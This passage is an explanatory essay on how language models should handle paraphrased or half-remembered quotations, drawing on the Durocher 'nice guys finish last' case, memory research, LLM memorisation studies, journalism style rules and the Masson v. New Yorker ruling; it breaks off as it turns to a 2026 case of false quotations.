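# How language models should handle paraphrased or half-remembered quotations from real people

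## Quotation, paraphrase and the ways each can be wrong

A quotation repeats a person's exact words, while a paraphrase gives their meaning in someone else's words. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to choose between the two when people ask what a politician promised, how a philosopher put a point, or who came up with a famous line. These models are trained on an enormous body of text and write by predicting one small piece of text at a time. They can often give the general meaning of a remark but be unreliable on its exact wording, the occasion, or even the speaker.

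People disagree about what a model should do when it only half-remembers a quotation. Some would let it use quotation marks only for exact words. Others accept a faithful paraphrase under the person's name, or a quotation from memory if the model also states how sure it is. The most cautious would not have it attribute the words to anyone. Choosing between these policies requires some understanding of what readers can expect from a quotation and from a paraphrase, and how each can be wrong.

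### What each form promises

In July 1946 Leo Durocher, the manager of the Brooklyn Dodgers baseball team, sat in a New York dugout and ran down that night's opponents, the New York Giants. Frank Graham, a sportswriter, put the scene in his newspaper column. Another writer could report a piece of it in any of these forms:

- Direct quotation: Durocher said, "The nice guys are all over there, in seventh place."
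- Attributed paraphrase: Durocher said that the Giants were pleasant men with a poor place in the standings.
- Mixed form: Durocher said that the Giants, "the nicest guys in the world", were in seventh place.

A direct quotation presents the words in quotation marks as exactly the ones the speaker used, in the same order. Readers are therefore entitled to draw conclusions from the wording itself, for instance from Durocher saying "seventh" when he might have said "last".

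In an attributed paraphrase, the reporter uses their own words, without quotation marks, to convey what a named person said. The reader can expect it to match the meaning of the remark, and roughly its strength, but should read nothing into the choice of words. In the mixed form, the reporter sets a few quoted words inside a paraphrase. The quoted words must be exact, and the rest must be faithful to the meaning. This form suits someone who remembers one vivid phrase but not the sentence around it. The risk is that the reporter, by writing the rest of the sentence, also decides what the quoted words are about.

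A report that changes a speaker's meaning is wrong with or without quotation marks. In his 1975 autobiography, *Nice Guys Finish Last*, Durocher described a party after the Dodgers lost the 1962 playoff, when he was a coach under another manager. Someone at the table said the team would have won with Durocher in charge. By his own account, he answered "Maybe" and added that he would have liked to go into the ninth inning with a two-run lead. The newspapers, as he recalled them, turned that "maybe" into a boast that he would have won the pennant. The Dodgers' general manager announced that Durocher was fired if he had said it, then investigated and, according to Durocher, found that his version was accurate.

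### The kinds of error

A misquotation credits the right person with the wrong words. Winston Churchill spoke of "blood, toil, tears, and sweat", but people remember it as "blood, sweat, and tears". The example comes from The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Said It?*, a digest of an essay by the quotation researcher Ralph Keyes.

A misattribution credits real words to the wrong person. "Any man who hates dogs and children can't be all bad" is commonly credited to the comedian W.C. Fields, but according to Keyes (1992), in *Nice Guys Finish Seventh*, somebody else said it about him. A quotation can also have both the wrong speaker and the wrong wording. Commentators have credited "No plan survives contact with the enemy" to Eisenhower, Napoleon and Patton, but The Wilson Quarterly attributes the idea to the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who put it less neatly.

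A fabricated quotation credits a person with words that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had said or written before. "Say it ain't so, Joe" is probably one. A small boy supposedly said it to the ballplayer Joe Jackson outside a courthouse in 1920, during the scandal over the fixed 1919 World Series. According to Keyes, whose findings Chuck (2011) summarised in *Billy Ball*, one sportswriter printed an earlier form of the line, others at the scene printed nothing like it, and Jackson always denied that it happened. Keyes concluded that Jackson was probably right.

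It can be impossible to tell whether a false quotation is a fabrication or a misattribution. John F. Kennedy wrongly credited Edmund Burke with the line about evil triumphing when good men do nothing, and nobody knows where it came from. The error is misattribution if a forgotten author wrote the line, and fabrication if someone made it up to sound like Burke.

A wrong-source error credits a person's real words to a book, speech or interview in which they do not appear. For example, it is wrong to cite *Baseball Digest* for Durocher's "seventh place", because its reprint of Graham's column had "last place".

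A quotation can also mislead when every word is right. Durocher recalled naming the Giants' players as they came up the dugout steps and finishing with "Nice guys. Finish last." He complained that other writers ran the two sentences together, so that he seemed to be saying a decent person could not succeed. If his memory was right, the writers kept all four words in order but left out the list of players, which showed that he was mocking one team.

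### "Nice guys finish last"

Durocher probably misremembered at least the wording. *The day Leo Durocher said "Nice guys finish last"*, from This Day in Quotes, reproduces Graham's column. In it, the broadcaster Red Barber asks Durocher why he can't be a nice guy for a change. Durocher asks whether anyone knows a nicer guy than Mel Ott, the Giants' manager, or any of the other Giants. "And where are they? In seventh place!" He says that he is not a nice guy and is in first place, then waves at the other dugout and repeats the point.

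The remark began to change within days. Most of the later versions below come from Barry Popik's *Nice guys finish last*, a collection of dated clippings.

| Date | Where it appeared | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 1946 | Graham's column, *New York Journal-American* | "The nice guys are all over there, in seventh place." |
| 8 July 1946 | Graham's column in the *Ottawa Journal* | "The nice guys over there are in last place." |
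| 17 July 1946 | Headline, *Sporting News* | "'Nice Guys' Wind Up in Last Place, Scoffs Lippy" |
| August 1946 | Associated Press and others | "Nice guys don't win pennants" |
| April 1948 | Title of Durocher's article in *Cosmopolitan* | "Nice Guys Finish Last" |
| 1952 | Graham's own history of the Giants | "The nice guys are over there in last place." |
| 1975 | Durocher's autobiography | "They'll finish last. Nice guys. Finish last." |

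Keyes found "seventh place" in the *Journal-American* on microfilm and dated the change to "last place" from the *Baseball Digest* reprint that autumn. But the Ottawa clipping shows that "last place" was already in print under Graham's name two days after the original. Chuck quotes Keyes as crediting the concept to Durocher and "its pithy version to the press".

Sources also disagree about the date. *The Yale Book of Quotations* puts the remark on 6 July and the column on 7 July. But Baseball Reference's *Philadelphia Phillies vs New York Giants Box Score* shows the Giants at home to Philadelphia on the 6th, and its *Brooklyn Dodgers vs New York Giants Box Score* confirms that they played Brooklyn the night before. Graham's 1952 book also gives 5 July, and the quotation site WIST (2022) dates the column to the 6th, which fits a remark made the day before.

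The Giants were probably eighth in the eight-team league when Durocher spoke. Baseball Reference gives their record after the first game on 7 July as 32 wins and 41 losses. They had won on 5, 6 and 7 July, so they were 29–41 before those wins, when he made the remark. Baseball Reference's *Pittsburgh Pirates vs Cincinnati Reds Box Score* gives Pittsburgh's record after its games of 4 July as 29–40. Whoever changed "seventh" to "last" may have been correcting the fact, but the change made the quotation less accurate.

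The short form keeps the nice guys, the scorn and the link between niceness and losing, but it omits Ott, the Giants and Durocher's boast about his own team's first place, which made the remark a taunt aimed at the opposing team. It also turns a position in the July standings into a final result, since teams finish only in autumn, though the Giants did finish last that year. Most importantly, it turns a remark about particular men into a general claim. WIST lists the four words under Durocher's name with the label "Paraphrase", which is a fair description as long as they are not put in quotation marks.

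### Why people keep the sense and lose the wording

Nobody in the dugout seems to have recorded the exact words. Durocher wrote admiringly that Graham quoted people word for word without ever taking notes, but there is good reason to doubt that anyone can do this reliably.

In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs published an experiment on how long listeners remember the form of a sentence. Ninety-six people heard 24 taped passages, each followed by a test sentence that either repeated a sentence from the passage exactly or altered it slightly. Some alterations changed the meaning, while others changed only the form, for example by switching between active and passive. The listeners answered "identical" or "changed", rated their confidence, and said whether any change was in meaning or form. The test sentence came either immediately after the original or after another 80 or 160 syllables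 of the passage.

In Sachs's study, listeners who were tested immediately after hearing a sentence detected every kind of change to it well. After a delay of 80 to 160 syllables, they still noticed changes of meaning but recognized changes in syntax at close to chance. At an ordinary speaking rate, 80 syllables take about twenty seconds. Sachs concluded that listeners store a sentence's original form only until they have understood it, and after that store its meaning.

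Her listeners heard ordinary prose once, so the result applies to conversation in a dugout but not to a slogan or a prayer that someone has heard a hundred times. Graham's task was harder than theirs, since he had to produce the sentences and not just recognise them. A listener in this position remembers the gist, which is the meaning of what someone said as distinct from its wording. To pass it on, the listener must supply new words, and these will feel like the remembered ones.

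### How a language model comes to half-remember

A language model can also produce something like a half-remembered quotation, but for a different reason. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that, given some text, it assigns a higher probability to the tokens that came next. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. It does not look anything up unless its developers have connected it to a search tool.

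On this view, memorisation is a matter of degree. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes it as unusually high probability on particular sequences from the training data, and adds that a model may hold many near-exact variants of a passage at once. The probability of an entire passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that a model that assigns 90% to the right token at every step will reproduce a 50-token passage exactly only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). One of Meta's early Llama models had about a 35% chance of reproducing a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. A probability that high makes sense only if the model had stored the passage in some form. Most of the 14 models they tested had not memorised most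 of the 200 books, though Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few, including *1984*, almost whole.

Repetition explains much of the difference. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted chosen sequences into the continued training of Pythia, a family of research models, and found that a model could reproduce a sequence only after it had recurred a fair number of times. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the sequences that Pythia models had memorised, meaning those where the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Most were recitations of text with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as Bible verses and software licences. Some were reconstructions of text with a pattern regular enough for the model to fill in. The rest were recollections of rarer text, and their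 share of memorised sequences grew from 4.49% in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest.

Repeating a passage in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model can recite it, since developers can train against verbatim memorization. *Apertus* (2025) reports on two models whose training skipped selected tokens, so that they never learned an unbroken run of text. Neither could recite passages that had appeared in training as many as 128 times.

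Language models do not memorise most of their training text well enough to recite it. In *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a multilingual model given the first half of documents from its training data usually continued them in different words. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, in which the model reproduces the content of a text in other words, and finds that models very often learn facts without memorising any document that contains them. Factual memorisation is the closest a model comes to remembering the gist of a text. When asked for a quotation it has learned only in this way, a model builds a sentence from the content, the speaker's usual style and common patterns of English. The result is occasionally exact, by luck or because the wording is predictable. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a model completed a significant fraction of test sequences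 word for word although the experimenters had removed every verbatim copy from its training data.

A language model produces recited and reconstructed sentences in the same way, one token at a time, and both are equally fluent. It can put quotation marks around either. How often models get the wording wrong has to be measured, but the Durocher case suggests where to expect errors. "Nice guys finish last" has been a magazine title, a book title and a proverb, so a model has probably seen it often enough to recite it perfectly, but it is a misquotation. The longer remark appears on far fewer pages, in conflicting versions. After "The nice guys are all over there, in", both "seventh" and "last" have appeared in print. The full sentence is about a dozen tokens long, and a model that got each token right 90% of the time would get the whole sentence right less than a third of the time.

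## The view that quotation marks require the exact words

The simplest precaution against misquotation is to forbid a model to use quotation marks unless the source text is in its context. Journalists and scholars have long claimed to follow a similar rule, that a writer should either quote exactly or paraphrase.

### Why the wording matters

A writer who quotes when a paraphrase would do is usually offering the words as evidence. *Quote … Unquote* (2006), a conference paper on argumentation, points out that writers often quote to prove that someone holds a view and should answer for it. A quotation can't prove this if the words are the writer's own.

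Readers can seldom catch a misquotation, because it looks just like an accurate quotation and the reporter usually has the only notes or recording of the interview.

Small changes can also matter more than the writer expects. Adrienne Lehrer, a linguist at the University of Arizona, compared press quotations with tape recordings. In one of her examples, reported by the Deseret News, a presidential candidate asked, "Isn't the real question, will we be better off?" The printed version turned this into an assertion, "The real question is, will we be better off?" Another speaker said "Spanish" and the writer changed it to "Mexican".

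In 2013 the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd quoted Chirlane McCray, whose husband was running for mayor of New York, as saying that his rival Christine Quinn was inaccessible on issues like "taking care of children at a young age and paid sick leave". *Journalistic quotation accuracy*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, compares the quotation with the recording. McCray had complained that Quinn did not speak to the concerns of women with young children, and had then said, separately, that Quinn was not accessible. Dowd joined the two remarks in reverse order. Commenters disagreed about whether the splice made McCray seem to be mocking Quinn for having no children. The *Times* substituted a fuller quotation and printed a correction. As one commenter noted, Dowd's version would have been a fair summary without the quotation marks, so Dowd could have followed the rule just by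 leaving them out.

### What the rules allow

News agencies have some of the strictest rules. The Associated Press's stylebook includes the rule "Never alter quotations even to correct minor grammatical errors or word usage." Haapanen (2017), in *Quoting Practices in Written Journalism*, takes it from the 2009 edition, and News Literacy Matters (2019) cites the same wording. Reporters may replace a casual slip of the tongue with an ellipsis, but only with extreme caution. The Associated Press (2024) also requires accurate and precise quotations in its statement of news values. Quotes are "sacrosanct" under Reuters' *Standards & Values*, and the only change a reporter may make is to delete a redundant word or clause, if the sense stays the same.

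Other organisations set slightly different limits. The *New York Times* tells its writers to leave out syllables like "um" and lets them delete false starts judiciously. The Austrian press code bars quotation marks around a passage that gives only the general sense of a statement. The American broadcaster PBS, which cites a Supreme Court ruling on altered quotations, lets producers condense what someone said but not create a statement the person never made, even one that sounds like them. Its rule of thumb is to keep the subject, verb and object of a sentence together.

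Academic style manuals assume a written source that readers can look up, so they put more emphasis on showing where a quotation came from and how it was changed. The manuals of the American Psychological Association (APA), the Modern Language Association and the University of Chicago Press all have writers mark omissions with an ellipsis and put inserted words in square brackets. The APA asks for a page number, or a paragraph number where there are no pages, with every direct quotation, but not with every paraphrase. All three manuals recommend finding the original source. A writer who can't find it should name both the original author and the source where the writer found the words.

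That last requirement is hard for a language model to meet. Most of what it has learned about spoken remarks is second-hand, as with Durocher's, and without a search tool it usually cannot tell which page the wording came from.

### What counts as a match

Taken literally, the rule would require reporters to print every "um", which almost none of them do. Rahul Bhargava, in Northeastern University's *Whose Quotes Get Cleaned Up?* (2026), collected 36,045 quotations that 45 American news sites published on 13 February 2026, and found "um" in eight of them. One came from a *New York Times* article about Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez at a security conference in Munich, under a headline that mentioned her "stumbles". None of the other seven came from a politician. Bhargava had no recordings, so the count does not show how many fillers editors removed.

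A sensible standard for quoting speech is therefore to keep every word, in order, except fillers and false starts, which the writer should drop for every speaker. Mary Creane, a long-time *Boston Globe* editor whom Bhargava consulted, is stricter and marks even a missing "um" with an ellipsis.

Grammar is a harder case, because correcting it changes real words. The Associated Press forbids such corrections, while more lenient guidebooks let a reporter fix a word or two to spare the speaker embarrassment. A former Newfoundland correspondent, writing for the Canadian Journalism Foundation, wondered why he should tidy the premier's sentences and not a fisherman's. Tidying can also mislead readers about how officials speak. The columnist Mike Royko told the Los Angeles Times that when he began taking a tape recorder to Chicago's city council, readers thought he was joking, because they "didn't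 know aldermen talked that way."

On this view, a quotation must keep the speaker's original grammar. A reporter who finds it too unkind to print the errors can paraphrase or quote only the grammatical part. A language model that rebuilds a sentence from common patterns of English will probably correct the grammar, so its version would not count as an exact quotation.

Spoken remarks often reach print in several versions. Language Log's *Approximate quotations* compares coverage of a speech that Mitt Romney gave in Des Moines in August 2012 with the recording, which the television network C-SPAN posted the same day:

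| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Recording | "We must restore, and I will restore, work into welfare." |
| *USA Today* | "We must restore, and I will restore, work for welfare!" |
| *The Washington Post* | "We must restore it, and I will restore work in welfare." |
| ABC News | "We must restore work in welfare." |
| *New York Daily News* | "I will restore work to welfare" |

The preposition is different in almost every version, and none of the four outlets has the right one. Here the recording shows which word was used. Without a recording, a reader can't tell which version is right, as in an example from Columbia Journalism Review's *Quotus Interruptus* (2011). After the baseball player Derek Jeter reached 3,000 hits, *USA Today* quoted him as saying "I felt a lot of pressure to do it here", while *The New York Times* had "There was a lot of pressure to do it here." The first is about his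 feelings and the second about his situation. If only witnesses' accounts survive, a writer can at most match one of them exactly and name it.

A speaker quoted in translation never said the quoted words, but journalists still use quotation marks. The Finnish journalists whom Haapanen interviewed saw no problem in turning English interviews into direct quotations in Finnish. *Translingual Quoting in Journalism* (Haapanen and Perrin, 2019) describes a study by Kayo Matsushita of how six Japanese newspapers quoted Barack Obama's victory and inauguration speeches. She checked 150 direct quotations in 45 articles and found that 53% of the departures from the English were omissions, 31% substitutions and 10% additions. The newspapers tended to keep the quotation marks even where they had noticeably changed the words. Journalists told her that they worried less about Obama's staff, who were unlikely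 to check, than about Japanese readers finding the phrasing too difficult.

The strict rule can apply to translations if writers say whose words they are quoting. René Descartes wrote "je pense, donc je suis". English translators have translated this as both "I think, therefore I am" and "I am thinking, therefore I exist", and each is an exact quotation of a translator. Writers who quote a published translation should copy it word for word and name it, while those who make a new one can only match the meaning, without adding or omitting anything, and should label it as a translation. Some news agency journalists instead use the mixed form, quoting only a striking word or two.

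### How often people get the words right

Reporters often break the rule. Lehrer found that 40% of the quotations in national publications' coverage of the 1984 presidential debates were not verbatim. Among Arizona newspaper reporters and writers for university publications, only 10% were verbatim. The national writers probably did better because the debates were on television and transcripts were easy to get. Johnson Barella, whose 2005 study Haapanen summarises, checked quotations from press conferences and speeches and found that one in five was absolutely verbatim. Haapanen compared recordings of 17 interviews and three press conferences in Finland with the 21 articles based on them, and found that the wording survived unchanged only in very rare cases.

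A single altered word counts as a failure in these figures, and most failures do little harm. Lehrer considered most of the misquotations trivial and seldom found one that conflicted with what the speaker had meant. She blamed memory, which fits what Sachs found.

Haapanen and Perrin (2017), in *Media and Quoting*, print part of an interview with a Chinese engineer who had moved to Finland. The published quotation ends, "It was hard to accept." In the interview, the journalist asked whether the situation was hard to accept, and the engineer answered "yes yes it was". Because she agreed, a paraphrase could fairly have reported that she found it hard to accept, but the quotation gives readers the impression that she raised the subject and chose those words.

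Reviews of "quotation accuracy" in medical journals report lower error rates, but in that field a quotation is a claim with a reference attached, usually in the citing author's own words. It counts as an error if the cited paper does not support it. For example, one article referred to "42 patients" where its source had described "42 abscesses in 40 patients".

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of claims attributed to cited sources were wrong and 11.9% were seriously wrong. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) recalculated the rate for original research articles and got 14.5%. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covered 46 studies and about 32,000 claims, and estimated that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% seriously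 wrong. The estimate fell from 25.4% because many of the older studies had counted errors per reference, although authors often cite the same reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this, the rate for the original 28 studies was 17.0%, and they found no improvement over the decades.

The medical figures therefore don't measure how accurately people copy words, but they are relevant to paraphrase, which the strict rule treats as the safe alternative. Researchers misreported about one claim in six when paraphrasing papers they could have checked, so a model that drops the quotation marks could still often misreport what someone said.

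The newspaper studies are better evidence that people cannot quote reliably from notes and memory than that readers should expect only the gist from quotation marks. Finland's press council has taken roughly the latter view, ruling that direct quotations need not be verbatim as long as the factual content stays the same. But American journalists don't behave as though this were their convention. When the McCray recording came out, Dowd said that she had "screwed up" and blamed a noisy coffee shop. A reporter who told The Fine Print that she does not quote perfectly verbatim wondered aloud whether she would get into trouble for admitting it, and said that automatic transcripts make loose quoting hard to defend.

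### The rule for a language model

Under the strict rule, a language model must paraphrase a person's words, without quotation marks, if it has them only from memory. It may quote a document that the user has pasted in or that a search tool has fetched, and some software can copy a passage into the answer so that the model doesn't have to retype it.

The rule's main advantage is that it works even if the model can't accurately estimate how reliable its recall is. It is also easy to enforce, since anyone with the model's source documents can check whether they contain the quoted words.

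The main objection to this view is that it would stop a model from quoting "To be, or not to be, that is the question". That line appears thousands of times in any large model's training data, so the model will almost certainly get it right. A user who asks how a sonnet begins wants the exact words, so a paraphrase is little help. Human editors do not ask a columnist to look up Hamlet's line. A rule that treats such lines like a senator's remark in a local paper would block many correct quotations to prevent errors the model would almost certainly not make.

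A defender of the rule can answer that famous quotations are often inaccurate. Many of the lines people feel surest of are wrong, including "blood, sweat, and tears" and "Nice guys finish last". Merrill Perlman, in the Columbia Journalism Review, adds "Play it again, Sam", which nobody says in *Casablanca*, and Marie Antoinette's "Let them eat cake". Each gets plenty of search hits and presumably appears often in a model's training data too. An exemption for famous lines would allow all of these misquotations along with Shakespeare's lines. Even the wording of Hamlet's line depends on the edition, since the first printed version, from 1603, has "To be, or not to be, ay, there's the point".

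This argument works against exempting famous lines, but not against exempting lines that somebody has checked. A developer could ask a model for Hamlet's line a thousand times, compare the results with a standard edition, and permit quotation marks if every result matched. The same test would work for well-known scripture, poems and founding documents, which are much of the reason the strict rule looks absurd. A defender of the rule could accept this exemption without giving up the principle, because the quotation marks would rest on a comparison with the text and not on the model's memory alone. The exemption would not cover the far larger number of remarks that nobody has tested.

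Under the strict rule, a model working from memory could not quote Durocher as saying "Nice guys finish last" in the dugout. It also could not quote him as saying "The nice guys are all over there, in seventh place", although that is what Graham first printed. It could write that Durocher mocked the Giants in July 1946 as nice men near the bottom of the league, and that the press later shortened the remark into a proverb.

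If the model had Graham's column, it could quote the "seventh place" sentence as long as it credited the column, because nobody has a recording of Durocher to compare it with. It could also quote "Nice Guys Finish Last" as the title of the article Durocher published in *Cosmopolitan* in 1948. Those four words are a misquotation only when someone presents them as what he said in the dugout.

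## The view that a faithful paraphrase may carry a person's name

Some people think a model may put a person's name to a remark as long as it gets the meaning right and leaves out the quotation marks. Under the strict rule, a model paraphrases when it can't quote, but these people think paraphrase is often the better answer even when it can. Someone who asks what Durocher thought of the Giants, or what a senator promised about pensions, usually wants to know what the person claimed, and the model can convey that in its own words.

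This policy suits models because they often learn the content of a text without its wording. It also lets them report most of what people have said, which nobody recorded word for word. Naming the speaker gives that person credit and gives the reader more to look up.

### Reporting the sense of a remark

Thucydides, the fifth-century BC Athenian historian, had the same problem with the speeches in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*. He had heard some of them himself and learned of others from informants, and he wrote that it was hard to remember any of them word for word. He had each speaker say what Thucydides thought the occasion called for, while keeping as close as he could to "the general sense of what they really said" (Richard Crawley's translation).

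These aims can conflict, and historians still argue about how Thucydides balanced them. A writer needs evidence about a speech to give its general sense, but only some knowledge of the speaker and the situation to work out what the occasion called for. Language models are very good at this second kind of guesswork. Given a politician and a topic, they can write what that politician would plausibly have said. The case for paraphrase covers only the general sense of what someone actually said. Thucydides also explained his method near the start of his book, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question may see only the answer.

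In "On Saying That" (1968), the American philosopher Donald Davidson explained what makes this kind of report true. He treated his example, "Galileo said that the earth moves," as two utterances. The first is "Galileo said that", in which "that" points forward to the reporter's next utterance. The second is "The earth moves." The report is true if Galileo, in some utterance of his own, said the same thing as the reporter says with "The earth moves." Davidson called two people in this position samesayers. Galileo did not write in English, so the match cannot depend on the two using the same words.

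Repeating a speaker's exact words can make a report false. Durocher boasted to Graham and others in the dugout that he was in first place. If Graham had written, without quotation marks, that Durocher said I am in first place, "I" would have meant Graham. To keep Durocher's meaning, Graham would have to change "I" to "he".

Davidson's account also requires an actual utterance. If Galileo had believed that the earth moves but never told anyone, a report that he said so would be false, even if it captured his opinion exactly. The legend that he muttered "And yet it moves" after his trial is probably false, but the report that he said the earth moves is still true because he defended the idea in print.

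Davidson did not say exactly how close two utterances must be to say the same thing, and left this largely to ordinary judgement. A one-sentence report of an hour-long speech can be fair even if no sentence in the speech matches it. His theory therefore gives a paraphrase a standard to meet but no way to measure how far it falls short.

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig went further in "Quotations as Demonstrations" (1990), arguing that even direct quotation need not be verbatim. They compared quoting to other kinds of demonstration. Someone imitating a friend's tennis serve may swing an empty hand, and viewers understand that the friend uses a racket. Similarly, a person who quotes someone picks out some features of the original, such as the tone, accent, emotion or words, and expects listeners to ignore the rest. A storyteller can say "and he went, blah blah blah" to depict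 a tedious speech without repeating its words.

This describes conversation well, but it is much less helpful for written answers. A listener can tell from the mocking voice what the storyteller is imitating, whereas a reader sees only quotation marks and will normally assume the wording is exact. Defenders of paraphrase don't need to accept the whole theory. They can agree that wording is only one of the things worth conveying about a remark, and leave out the quotation marks when they aren't conveying the exact wording.

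### *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court considered how far a writer may change someone's words inside quotation marks before the law treats the quotation as false.

The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson became projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives in 1980. He grew disillusioned with Freudian psychology and presented his own theories in a 1981 lecture, and the board soon dismissed him. Janet Malcolm then interviewed him for *The New Yorker* and recorded more than 40 hours of tape. Her article appeared in December 1983 and came out as a book the next year. It quoted Masson at length and made him look vain and foolish, largely through the quotations.

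When Masson complained, Malcolm replied that he had said everything she quoted "almost word for word", apart from changes to correct the syntax. Masson sued for libel. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, it concerned six passages, none of which matched the tapes. Malcolm said she had not recorded some of their conversations, but had typed up her notes of them and thrown away the handwritten originals. Masson denied that she had taken any notes.

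| What Malcolm printed | What was on the tapes | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| To the heads of the archives, "I was like an intellectual gigolo" | They found him "a private asset but a public liability", and too junior to associate with openly | A jury could find a material difference |
| He would have made Freud's house "a place of sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless"; at another point, he and a friend would have "great parties" there | A closer question, but still one for a jury |
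| He changed his middle name to Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was a return to his family's roots | No material difference |
| Of a closing remark that psychoanalysis was sterile: "I don't know why I put it in" | "I really believe it" | A jury could find a material difference |
| Analysts would call him, after Freud, "the greatest analyst who ever lived" | "It's me alone", about holding a position that no other analyst held | A jury could find a material difference |
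| Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, urged silence as "the honorable thing to do", but "he had the wrong man" | The same reply, but Eissler had also said that silence would save face and might win him his place back | A jury could find a material difference |

Malcolm's defence resembled the argument for paraphrase. According to the encyclopedia article *Masson v. Malcolm et al*, she argued that the inexact quotations captured the essence of what Masson meant. The lower courts ruled for her without a trial, finding that the passages were either substantially true or "rational interpretations" of what Masson had said.

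The Supreme Court reversed that decision. As a public figure, Masson had to show that Malcolm had published a defamatory falsehood knowing that it was false or with reckless disregard for whether it was. So the Court had to decide what makes a quotation false. Masson proposed that any deliberate change beyond grammar and syntax should count. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, thought this too strict. He observed that interviewers who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and that even a taped remark needs punctuation and editing. A column on the case in the New York Law Journal agreed that most journalists change quotations much of the time, without meaning any harm.

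Kennedy held instead that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it results in "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". He took meaning to include more than the facts asserted. Attributing an invented boast to someone can injure their reputation even if the boast is true, because it makes them look boastful.

He also rejected the lower courts' standard. The law protects a writer's rational interpretation of an ambiguous source, but quotation marks indicate that the writer is not interpreting. If journalists could put any reasonable reading of a conversation in quotation marks, readers could not tell the subject's statements from the author's.

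Justice Byron White, joined by Antonin Scalia, would have been stricter. In his view, reporters who credit someone with words they know the person didn't say have published a knowing falsehood, even if the meaning is the same. White thought reporters with imperfect notes could simply "report their story without purporting to quote", which is what defenders of paraphrase recommend.

The ruling held that a jury should consider five of the six passages, but did not decide whether Malcolm had libelled anyone. Two trials followed. According to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the second jury found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires.

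*Masson* supports the case for paraphrase by tying the harm of a misquotation to its meaning. But its rule covers when a public figure in the United States can win damages, and a writer can satisfy it and still behave badly. White gave the example of Malcolm falsely quoting Masson as saying he wore contact lenses. He expected a judge to dismiss a lawsuit over that because the quotation would not hurt Masson's reputation. An editor who found out would still have good reason to object.

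The law is also more lenient about paraphrase than about quotation, because writers who interpret an ambiguous source in their own words can still rely on the rational interpretation defence. Language models should meet a stricter standard, since a model that followed this one could attribute a strained reading to a real person just by leaving out the quotation marks.

### A test for an attributed paraphrase

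A paraphrase is fit to carry someone's name if it meets four conditions:

- **Original:** there is an identifiable speech, text or conversation in which the person said it.
- **Acceptance:** the speaker, shown the original and the paraphrase together, would agree that the paraphrase reports it fairly.
- **Strength and scope:** the paraphrase is as confident as the original and covers the same people, times and cases.
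- **No additions:** the reporter has not supplied any claim, reason, image or judgement.

A faithful paraphrase need not be based on a single sentence. A model can say, without citing a page, that Charles Darwin argued that species change through natural selection, because he argued it throughout *On the Origin of Species*. But a claim that Darwin once told a friend something must be based on a particular letter or conversation.

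The speaker's acceptance is the hardest condition to apply. Dead speakers can't be consulted, and living ones may disown an embarrassing remark or adopt a flattering version of it. Durocher complained about "Nice guys finish last" but also used it as a title. The test therefore has to be whether a fair-minded speaker with the original at hand would accept the paraphrase, and the paraphrase must still be compared with that original.

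An example is the paraphrase "In July 1946 Durocher mocked the Giants as nice men near the bottom of the league", which is based on the exchange Graham reported in his column. Durocher's own account in 1975 had different wording but the same target and scorn, so he would probably have accepted the paraphrase. Like the original remark, it is about one team at one point in a season, and it adds nothing. It also avoids a choice between "seventh" and "last", since "near the bottom" is right either way.

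The paraphrase "Durocher said that nice people never win" is too broad, because it turns a taunt about one baseball team into a claim about life in general. Most people who half-remember the remark, and probably most models, would be more likely to produce this version than a faithful one.

A remark on the Masson tapes shows how a paraphrase can overstate what someone said. Masson said he thought the last sentence of his lecture to fellow analysts was "possibly" a needlessly insulting way to end. A reporter might write that Masson admitted ending his lecture with a gratuitous insult. That paraphrase has a real source and refers to the right sentence of the right lecture, but it drops "I think" and "possibly", which turns a tentative remark into a flat concession. The word "admitted" makes this worse by presenting the remark as a confession. It would be fairer to write that Masson said the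 ending had perhaps been needlessly offensive.

Hedges like "possibly" are easy to lose in a paraphrase because the sentence makes sense without them. If a model is unsure how strongly someone put a point, it should use a neutral verb such as "said" and say that it doesn't know how firm the person was. It shouldn't add its own "possibly" to be safe, since that would understate the point if the speaker made it firmly.

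Vivid phrases cause a different problem. "Masson said that his superiors treated him like an intellectual gigolo" has no quotation marks, but it fails the test just as Malcolm's version does. The Court thought the phrase suggested someone who gives up intellectual integrity for gain, and Masson had said nothing like that on tape. Readers may also assume that a striking phrase came from the speaker, even in indirect speech. An attributed paraphrase should therefore use plain words, and a writer who wants to keep a memorable phrase should check it and quote it.

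### Removing the quotation marks

In March 2026 the journalist Peter Vandermeersch defended a set of false quotations by saying that they should have been paraphrases. He had been editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and then head of the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis. At the time he was a Mediahuis fellow writing about journalism and society, and he also published a Substack newsletter.

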